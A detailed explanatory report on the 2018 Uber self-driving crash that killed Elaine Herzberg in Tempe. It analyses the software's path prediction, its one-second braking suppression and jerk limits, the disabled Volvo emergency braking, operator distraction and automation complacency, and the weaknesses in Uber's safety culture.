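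Readers of Templeton's blog later argued in the comments on *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* over whether that report was accurate. One side pointed out that the software never rejected Herzberg as a false detection, as it might a plastic bag, but tracked her as a real object that it predicted would stay out of the car's path. The other side replied that the braking delay was itself a way of ignoring false alarms, so the report was essentially right. The timeline supports the first view up to 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay came only after that, so it can't explain why the software had failed to predict a collision for more than four seconds.

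The rules could also have caused false alarms. If the software had just relabelled a car turning across the road ahead, it would treat the car as static and predict an obstacle where there would soon be none. Similarly, in one scene simulated by Shah and colleagues, the car swerved aggressively to avoid other vehicles' badly predicted paths. More accurate forecasts can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards, whereas raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards.

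### What Uber could have expected

By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every run was complete. The NTSB report is inconsistent about how often operators met people crossing away from crosswalks, with "routinely" in one place and "occasionally" in another. Uber knew that it happened. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, cyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Part of the training took place on a closed course, with motorised dummies as pedestrians.

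The median at the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath, but it also had four signs telling people not to cross there. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day along a 500-foot stretch of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers and some of those counted may not have been crossing. Records for the previous ten years listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that part of the road.

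None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars included hitting a pedestrian, so previous encounters with people crossing must have ended safely. This is weak evidence that the software could handle them, because an operator may have braked or the pedestrian may have waited for the car to pass. A person pushing a bicycle across the road at night in front of an approaching car was unlikely on any single trip, but a fleet that repeats a route tens of thousands of times should expect unlikely events. The NTSB accepted that a developmental system would have trouble classifying objects, but it criticized Uber for not adequately managing a risk it should have anticipated.

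### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with new rules for predicting paths. When an object's class changed, the software now kept the object's earlier positions and used them all, along with the current class, to predict its path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB says Uber had planned some of its technical changes before the crash but does not specify which ones.

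At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software to assess what difference the changes would have made. The company reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. From 88 metres, the car could have stopped by slowing at just 2.3 metres per second squared.

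This result is plausible, since the earlier calculation also leaves ample room to stop. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had been studying for months. The new version also included other changes and assigned the correct label early, so the simulation didn't test whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough if the labels had kept switching.

A replay of one crash also could not show how often the new software would brake for people who were not about to step into the road. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after its changes, which included removing the braking delay, but at the time its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph around a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, which makes false alarms easier to avoid.

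## The one-second delay and the limits on braking

When Uber's software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a separate set of rules made the car wait one second. The rules then prohibited hard braking because it could no longer prevent the crash. Even without the wait, another limit would have kept the car from reaching its maximum permitted braking before it hit Herzberg.

### The emergency rules, step by step

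In ordinary driving, the software changed speed and direction gradually to keep the ride smooth. Gradual changes aren't always enough, such as when the car ahead brakes hard or a hidden pedestrian darts out. Uber defined such an emergency using two numbers, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. The deceleration figure is about three-quarters of what the Volvo's brakes could achieve at the crash site. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, and passengers feel it as the abruptness of a stop. At that rate, a car that isn't yet braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared.

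The NTSB's automation report and its final report describe the logic in prose. As an algorithm, it runs as follows:

1. Compare each object's predicted path with the car's. If they cross, calculate the braking needed to prevent a collision.
2. If that braking is within both limits, apply it.
3. If it would exceed either limit, treat the situation as an emergency and hold back the planned braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Meanwhile, check that the hazard is real and look for another path.
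4. If the operator steers, brakes or accelerates, hand over control.
5. If the hazard has gone after one second, drive on.
6. If the hazard remains but braking within both limits would now prevent a collision, brake as hard as the limits allow.
7. If a collision is no longer preventable within the limits, sound an alert and slow gradually. Do not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression".

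Step 6 offered less protection than it might seem to. The car entered the emergency routine only when its permitted braking was too weak to prevent a collision, and after a second without braking it was normally closer to the hazard and needed to brake even harder. Step 6 could therefore apply only if something changed during that second, such as a pedestrian stepping back, the car ahead speeding up, or the software revising its estimate of where an object was going. If a real hazard stayed where it was, the routine always ended in an alert and a gradual slowdown.

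The rules also weakened the car's response just as the danger increased. Suppose a car at 45 mph detects a stationary obstacle in its lane. Braking within both of Uber's limits, it needs about 42 metres to stop. If it detects the obstacle at 43 metres, it brakes and just manages to stop. If it detects the obstacle at 41 metres, it does nothing for a second and then slows gradually, hitting the obstacle at close to 40 mph unless the operator steps in. If it had started braking at 41 metres within the same limits, it would have hit the obstacle at about 10 mph.

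In this example, the alert would sound when the car was about 21 metres from the obstacle, or roughly one second away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react could not brake in time. The alert could help an operator who was already reacting, but it would come too late for one who wasn't paying attention.

### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber expected operators to intervene if a collision was truly imminent, but not if the software had made a mistake. However, the car did not alert operators when the software detected a hazard, so they had to recognise it themselves.

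In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It quoted an email from a year earlier in which several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that such manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation".

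The engineers' argument has some force, because Uber's software was prone to mistakes. Employees told Business Insider that it sometimes took the shadows of tree branches for moving objects and stopped the car. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road. But an operator too distracted to override a mistaken stop would also be too distracted to brake for a real pedestrian, and suppression removed the car's own response in that case.

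Comfort may have been another motive. Two days before the engineers' email, a product manager had circulated a document asking for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Employees also described pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for about April 2018. Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* summarised the same reporting and attributed the decision partly to that ride. The timing suggests a link, but the engineers gave only the safety reason in their email. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, so the change could have served both purposes. A few weeks later, according to Business Insider, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard.

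In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton thought it was defensible for a prototype to leave hard braking to a competent operator, since a person watching the road would notice a pedestrian earlier than the software and could brake more gently. But he struggled to think of a reason not to sound an alert when the software detected a probable obstacle.

### The last 1.2 seconds

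When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in time would have required a steady deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, more than Uber's limit of 7, so the software began to suppress braking.

Uber's software recognized the emergency too late for the car to stop within Uber's own limits on deceleration and jerk. To stop within both limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel straight along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds, when the software labelled Herzberg an unknown object partly in the car's path, a steady deceleration of just under 7 metres per second squared would still have stopped the car in time. But the jerk limit would have prevented the car from reaching that deceleration quickly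 enough.

The car was slowing for a planned right turn during the one-second hold, but its speed fell only to 40.5 mph. The hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from the point of collision. The software found that braking within its limits still could not prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the driving system. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown had begun by then. Even if it had, braking that built up at the maximum permitted jerk would have reduced the car's speed by only about 0.2 mph in the 0.18 seconds available. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

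An alert at the start of the hold, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably also have come too late. The operator looked up on her own about one second before impact. The alert might have made her look up slightly sooner, but at ordinary reaction times she would still not have braked before the car hit Herzberg.

### How much difference harder braking would have made

These impact speeds are estimates based on the speeds the NTSB recorded, not its own results. They assume the car was 22.3 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and not yet braking. They also assume that the brakes responded at once to the software's commands and that Herzberg was still in the car's path when it reached her.

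If a car slows at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed *v* depends on its initial speed *v*₀:

v² = v₀² − 2ad

With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, *v* is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph, which is less than half the actual impact speed. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, the car would have hit with about one-fifth as much energy.

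However, this result assumes that the brakes reach 7 metres per second squared instantly, which the jerk limit did not allow. If deceleration builds up from zero at a constant jerk *j*, then after *t* seconds the car's speed and the distance *x* it has covered are:

v = v₀ − jt²/2

x = v₀t − jt³/6

With a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, the car covers the 22.3 metres in a little over 1.2 seconds. By then it has slowed only to 15.5 metres per second, or 35 mph, and its deceleration is still below the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, braking reaches that maximum in 0.35 seconds, and the impact speed falls to 23 mph.

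| Response after the software detects the emergency | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 7 m/s², with no jerk limit | 17 |
| Immediate braking up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 23 |
| Immediate braking up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 |
| One-second wait, then braking up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 40 |
| What happened | 39 |

The estimated impact speed for braking after the one-second delay is slightly above the actual 39 mph because the estimate starts from the recorded speed of 40.5 mph and ignores the car's slowing for the turn. Even if the brakes had reached a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared instantly at the end of the delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 37 mph.

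Removing the delay alone would have achieved very little. Since the car could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, under Uber's rules it would have gone straight to the alert and gradual slowdown. If Uber had also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, the impact speed would have fallen by about 4 mph. Raising the jerk limit as well would have cut it by another 12 mph. But a higher jerk limit would have made almost no difference if the car had still waited a second before braking. The delay, the jerk limit and the rule against braking hard for an unavoidable crash each reduced the benefit of changing the others.

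The jerk limit also provided some of the protection against false alarms that Uber wanted from the delay. If the car had begun to brake at once under the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, found after half a second that the hazard was not real, and eased off the brakes at the same rate, it would have lost less than 3 mph in total. That might annoy the occupants, but it is much milder than an emergency stop. Waiting with the brakes off avoided this small slowdown, but in a real emergency it used up most of the time left for braking.

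These estimates depend on the assumptions. The car was already slowing at about 1.2 metres per second squared for its turn. If the emergency braking had come on top of that, the 35 mph estimate would fall to about 30 and the 23 mph estimate to about 22. Any lag in the brakes would raise the figures again. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would also have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for Herzberg to walk another 0.7 metres. The car's damage was slightly toward the passenger side, the side she was walking toward, so by then she might have been near the edge of its path, or even clear of it.

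Whether the car could have stopped in time depends on how quickly its brakes could have reached full strength. If it had braked at 0.92 g from the first instant, it would have stopped in about 20.7 metres, just short of Herzberg. But if its deceleration had built up at 20 metres per second cubed, it would have hit her at about 16 mph. By the time the software detected the emergency, preventing the crash by braking alone was barely possible, but the Volvo could easily have braked hard enough to make the impact much less severe.

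### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a developmental system can be expected to raise false alarms and miss objects. But it objected to combining this delay with a decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which it believed removed layers of protection and reduced safety. Its formal finding singled out the decision not to brake hard, which it said increased the risk of testing such vehicles on public roads.

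A short pause can filter out some false alarms. The rule against braking hard merely to soften a crash was more difficult to justify, because it applied only after the software had checked for a second and still predicted a collision. That prediction could still be wrong, making hard braking unnecessary, but if it was right, the rule meant the car would hit at a higher speed.

The NTSB also considered a prototype's backups when judging its limitations. A car that suppresses braking is less dangerous if another system or an attentive person can act instead. In Tempe, Volvo's own emergency braking was off and the operator was looking down. The agency's statement of probable cause does not mention action suppression.

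### Two accounts of the same braking system

Many descriptions of the crash state that Uber had disabled emergency braking. This claim usually traces back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released in May 2018, two months after the crash. The *Preliminary Report* stated that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. The report defined emergency braking as a deceleration above 6.5 metres per second squared and did not mention jerk. Citing Uber, it stated that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

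The final report of November 2019 changed all of these details. It said the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and it gave a higher deceleration threshold of 7 metres per second squared. It added the jerk limit and replaced the statement that emergency braking was not enabled with a description of the one-second hold and the conditional rules that followed it. It also recorded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

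The final report is the more reliable account. The agency had warned in the preliminary report that it might correct the information, and by 2019 its investigators had examined a detailed playback of the car's sensor data. Both reports agree that Uber's system did not brake hard for Herzberg and did not warn the operator in time for the warning to be useful. The main difference is that the preliminary report described emergency braking as off, while the final report describes a system that could sometimes brake up to its limits after the one-second delay.

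The preliminary version spread quickly. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2018 that the car had not stopped because the system for braking automatically in dangerous situations "had been disabled". This wording made it easy to confuse Uber's software with Volvo's factory system, which really was switched off whenever Uber's was driving. The confusion persists in recent papers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, lists disabled emergency braking among the causes of the crash without specifying which system it means. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) claims that Uber disabled the self-driving system's own emergency braking to avoid clashes with human intervention, a reason that neither NTSB account gives.

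IEEE Spectrum described the one-second hold correctly but wrongly reported that the system alerted the operator and handed back control when the hold began. According to the NTSB, the alert came only when the hold ended. The mistake makes the design look more reasonable than it was, because it suggests the operator had a full second's warning.

Templeton and a reader of his blog disagreed over whether "disabled" was the right word. Templeton objected that emergency braking is not simply on or off. If an early radar system slams on the brakes at every bridge, he argued, its designers don't have a usable emergency braking system to disable. The reader replied that turning off something that exists is disabling it, however badly it works. Templeton conceded that the word would be more accurate if Uber had a workable system and had turned it down to improve its demonstrations. In their email,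 the engineers described turning off an ability that the car already had, which partly supports the reader. But the email doesn't show how well that ability worked, and the final report shows that by March 2018 the rules were more complicated than on or off.

### How Uber removed the delay

After the crash, Uber shortened the action suppression hold to less than a second, tested the effect, and then eliminated the hold. The new software could also brake hard to soften a crash it could not prevent. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, but the NTSB does not mention any change to the 7 metres per second squared limit on deceleration. According to the estimates above, these changes would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 23 mph if the software had still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. In Uber's simulation, the car avoided the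 crash because the new software recognised the danger more than three seconds earlier.

Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased. Under the old rules, the car did not brake hard for any false emergency that disappeared within a second, so such braking should have been rare. Without the one-second hold, every false emergency could produce a hard stop. If such stops really did not increase, the new software must have detected very few false emergencies.

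But Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, which made false alarms easier to avoid. Under the new limits, a car at that speed can stop in about 11 metres. An object therefore has to be much closer than at 45 mph before it counts as an emergency, and at close range the lidar has more points to distinguish a person from a shadow or a pile of leaves. Uber had also changed how its software predicted paths, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the delay. Uber's statement, as the NTSB reports it, included neither the miles driven nor the false alarm rate. It also covered only hard braking, so gentler unnecessary slowing could have increased without affecting the result.

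The low speed also made the cars less likely to kill any pedestrian they hit, which is why Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, had asked Uber in May 2018 to keep its self-driving cars to 25 mph, as Fortune (2018) reported. Uber later expanded its testing, and by March 2020 it had about 20 cars in Pittsburgh and was testing up to four at a time in Washington, DC, during the day, according to VentureBeat (2020). The NTSB had finished its report four months earlier, so its evidence on false alarms without the delay comes only from the slow loop in Pittsburgh.

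## Why the other safeguards were missing

A prototype that holds back its own brakes needs another way to stop. In Tempe, the two possible backups were Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking and the people in the front seats. Uber's design switched off Volvo's system whenever the car was driving itself, and about five months before the crash Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

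### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

Volvo sold the XC90 with a system called City Safety, which warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals.

According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo gave the same two reasons for switching off City Safety during self-driving. First, Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Second, Volvo had not designed the brake module to rank competing commands, so the module would have had no rule for choosing if City Safety had called for a hard stop while Uber's software called for gentle slowing.

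Neither company mentioned false alarms as a reason. Interference between two sets of radars on one car can cause them, because a stray signal may look like an obstacle, but Uber's stated worry about false alarms was about mistakes by its own software. That worry led to the one-second hold on braking.

News stories often confused Volvo's automatic braking with Uber's. In its preliminary report of May 2018, the NTSB noted that Volvo's system was off but did not explain why. It then gave Uber's reason for not enabling emergency braking under computer control, which was to prevent erratic behaviour. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) applied that reason to Volvo's system. Meyer (2019) applied it to the car's "automated braking system" without specifying whether that was Volvo's or Uber's.

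IEEE Spectrum later correctly reported that Uber had switched off City Safety because of radar interference. According to Streetsblog (2019), Uber officials gave a vaguer version of the same explanation, saying that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that its automatic braking was not compatible at the time.

Uber's later changes support the technical explanation. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. City Safety then stayed on while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB accepted that Uber had originally been responding to technical difficulties, but found that switching off Volvo's system without replacing everything it could do had made the testing more dangerous.

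### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash to find out how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video from the car. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The simulated system detected her 50 metres away, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and, if the driver did nothing, began to brake 1.4 seconds before that moment. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

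The simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. City Safety's advantage was that it would have warned the driver and then braked at once. The car was about 26 metres from the point of impact 1.4 seconds before the crash. At the braking capacity that the Tempe police measured, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, leaving only about 5 metres for the brakes to build up force.

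Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possibilities that were not equally likely, so the result does not mean that City Safety had an 85% chance of preventing the crash. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is generous at night. City Safety relied on a camera as well as radar, and the simulated system detected Herzberg about 2.5 seconds before impact. In recordings from two forward-facing cameras that Uber had fitted, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Volvo's camera may have performed differently, and a half-second delay in detection would still have left a little time before braking was due to begin.

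The simulated speed of less than 10 mph also does not match the limits that the NTSB gives for City Safety. The system could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so those limits imply an impact at about 14 to 16 mph if she had still been in the way. The NTSB does not explain the difference. Even at 16 mph, the car would have hit her with only about a sixth of the energy it had at 39 mph.

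Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, ran a track test that did not assume perfect sensors. It drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed toward a motorised dummy crossing the road with a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, although the NTSB does not report how often each happened. In a separate test by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe.

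These tests support the NTSB's view that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But nobody tested City Safety with Uber's radars running beside it on the same frequencies. If Uber had left Volvo's system on without changing anything else, interference might have weakened it. To benefit from it reliably, Uber would have had to make the changes it made after the crash.

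### What the operator was doing

With Volvo's system off, Uber relied on the vehicle operator to intervene in an emergency. Its rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

The NTSB used video from a camera facing the driver's seat to measure how often the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked away. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash. She spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking toward the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip came during the previous loop, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. It lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a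 car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres.

Before the drive, the camera had recorded her placing a phone at the bottom of the console. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She also said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

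Her lawyers later gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her right knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records cannot settle this because they show only that the programme was playing, not whether she was watching it. The camera also did not capture the bottom of the console. In both accounts, she was looking away from the road.

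Two findings bear on whether an attentive person could have prevented the crash. Four days later, Tempe police drove the same car slowly toward an officer in dark clothing standing at the edge of the road with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (about 194 metres) away. Because the driver knew where to look, the distance is a better guide to the lighting than to when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg. The NTSB also found that nothing had blocked the operator's view of Herzberg from the moment the sensors first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

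At that point, though, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. It reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the lane to its left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

That estimate is probably too low. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time remaining before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. At 44 mph and 0.92 g, it stops in about 21 metres, which it would cover in about 1.1 seconds without braking. An operator could have waited about 2.7 seconds after reaching the straight, or 4.3 seconds after the sensors first detected Herzberg, and still stopped in time by braking as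 hard as possible. Someone who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have had more than a second to spare, even if she didn't see Herzberg until the car reached the straight.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other used a laptop in the passenger seat to follow the car's route and record unusual events. NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* calls the second person a co-pilot, whose duties included calling out road signs and noting when the car drove abnormally. In September and October 2017, Uber fitted its cars with the tablet and gave both jobs to a single operator. Vasquez, who had trained in both roles, switched to solo driving on 25 October.

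Uber told the NTSB that having one operator per car instead of two let it put more test cars on the road, and that the tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person. The NTSB agreed that recording was easier, but pointed out that the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to do it. A second person could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention. Employees raised similar objections at the time, according to Business Insider. One software engineer compared the extra work to looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time.

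In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton questioned whether switching to one operator per car made sense even as a way to test more. He argued that test cars are usually scarcer than people to sit in them, so using one operator saves money but adds little testing, except briefly while a company hires. Uber's staffing in Tempe gives his argument some support. The company had 40 cars there and 254 operators in ten teams, three of which were on shift when the crash happened. If the teams were of equal size, about 76 operators were on duty, almost enough to put two in every car. But these figures are from the time of the crash, and Uber may have had fewer operators when it made the switch.

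A second operator could have made a difference without being perfectly attentive. If two operators each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. In practice, they might distract each other or assume that the other was watching. But a colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for Vasquez to stream a programme for 40 minutes.

Uber could check on operators who worked alone, because the camera recorded them throughout each trip. Supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She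 had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Almost any three minutes of her video from the night of the crash would probably have revealed the problem.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

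### Automation complacency

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's long glances away from the road partly to automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. This is closely related to how people assume all is well when an alarm is silent. Researchers have found automation complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft cockpits and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making automation more reliable can make its supervisor worse at noticing when it fails. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as NTSB chairman, said that drivers perform poorly at tasks that require passive monitoring.

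Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the final report that this record of success explained why she took the risk. That may be part of the explanation, but she also knew that Uber prohibited phones, and she had put hers in place before the drive began. The NTSB itself described the 26.5-second glance as a clear case of deliberate distraction. Uber could have expected both complacency and deliberate distraction, and constant camera supervision would have helped with either.

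Complacency also makes it misleading to count a human supervisor as an independent safeguard. Suppose the software fails to respond to one hazard in 100, and an attentive operator misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 hazards. But if the operator looks away a third of the time because the software usually works, both will fail about once in 300 hazards. If engineers then halve the software's failures and the operator responds by looking away two-thirds of the time, the combined failure rate stays about the same.

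Uber's one-second hold left emergency braking to the operator. An attentive operator on an open road would normally have noticed a pedestrian well before the software recognised an emergency, and would already have been braking. An inattentive operator received no alert when the hold began, so nothing prompted her to look up. The hold could help only an operator who was watching but had not yet acted, for example because a child had just run out from behind a parked car. Even then, a driver may need 1.5 seconds to react, which is longer than the hold lasted.

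This weakness was hard to see during normal testing because attentive operators took over before the hold mattered, and there was usually no hazard when an operator was inattentive. Thousands of uneventful trips therefore gave little evidence of what would happen when a real hazard appeared in front of an inattentive operator.

### Safety and the smoother ride

Uber was testing its software under pressure to impress its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Managers of the self-driving unit feared that he would close it, Business Insider reported. In November 2017, two days before the engineers' email about suppressing emergency manoeuvres, a product manager had set the limit of one "bad experience" per demonstration ride. One developer thought this was a very high bar for such immature software. Others objected that comfort should not be a priority until the car was safe.

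The engineers gave only a safety reason in their email. But the two motives are compatible, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow both upsets its passengers and risks being hit from behind.

Uber stopped carrying the public in its test cars in the same month as the email. Unnecessary braking on ordinary test runs would therefore no longer have disturbed customers, so comfort mattered mainly for demonstrations and the eventual product. Yet the engineers suppressed emergency manoeuvres on all road tests. That fits their safety reason, although they may also have wanted to test the same software that they planned to demonstrate.

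The safety argument relied on an alert operator, but Uber had just removed the second operator and did not add a warning to help the one who remained. The engineers may still have been sincere. One of their colleagues told Business Insider that teams in the unit often did not know when another team had disabled a feature, so the people who restricted the brakes may have had little say over staffing.

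Business Insider's evidence varies in quality. Its reporters read the email and other internal documents, but the accounts of pressure come from unnamed employees, some of them clearly unhappy with their managers. At a staff meeting the week after the story ran, Khosrowshahi said that it did not truly reflect what had happened in the unit, but conceded, "We have screwed up." Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, dismissed the story as sensational and suggested that reporters had sought out people who no longer worked there. Business Insider replied in *'We have screwed up'* that its sources had all worked at Uber on the day of the crash, that several had approached it themselves, and that it had shared its findings with the company before publication.

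The documents establish the order of events but do not show that the comfort target caused the engineers' decision. The NTSB's final report gives only Uber's own explanation and does not discuss the demonstration rides.

The final report confirms only part of the May 2018 leak to The Information. Uber had restricted the car's response because of false alarms, but the restriction took effect only after the software had mispredicted Herzberg's path. In the comments on *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, Templeton wrote that he had suggested to the reporter that The Information had misunderstood its source, and that the reporter disagreed.

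### Did false braking cause earlier crashes?

Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. This record might seem to support the engineers' concern about hard braking. In one other case, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two incidents, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary test car.

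The NTSB does not attribute any of the 25 rear-end crashes to false braking. It also does not report how far the fleet had driven, a figure needed to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

If hard braking for false alarms had been causing many of these crashes, rear-end crashes per mile should have fallen after the engineers decided in November 2017 to suppress it. The NTSB report does not give the dates of the crashes, so it cannot show whether the rate fell.

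### Warnings and safety culture

Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, who managed test operations at Uber, emailed executives a warning about the testing programme, as Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, usually because the operator or the technology had behaved poorly. He also wrote that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely dismissed operators who repeatedly broke its rules.

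Miller's rate works out to about 14 cases of damage a month, while the crashes and incidents in the NTSB's count averaged about two. Both figures could be right, because the NTSB counted only events that happened while the software was driving, and Miller may have included scrapes during manual driving or parking. His complaint about discipline is consistent with Uber's decision to keep half of the operators it caught using phones.

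A lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a separate list of complaints a couple of days before the crash, according to Business Insider. The main complaint was the move to a single operator. Both emails arrived too late for executives to do much about them before 18 March, except stop the tests. But Uber had moved to single operators nearly five months earlier, and Business Insider's sources described longstanding concerns.

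The NTSB found weaknesses throughout the approach to safety at Uber's self-driving division. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the safety of its road tests. The head of operations did that job in addition to his own, without any background in safety management. A technical team worked on system safety, but nobody's main task was to consider how the limits on braking, the inactive Volvo system and the lone operator might combine.

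Uber's drug-testing policy is another example. The company required tests before hiring, at random and after crashes, but it never tested Vasquez, even after her supervisor arrived at the crash scene. A police specialist who examined her found no reason to test for alcohol or drugs, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. The lapse did not contribute to the crash, but it showed that Uber did not always follow its own written rules.

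Rewards could also discourage caution. Some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One was the distance a car travelled without human help, which fell when an operator took over early to be safe. Uber told Business Insider that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

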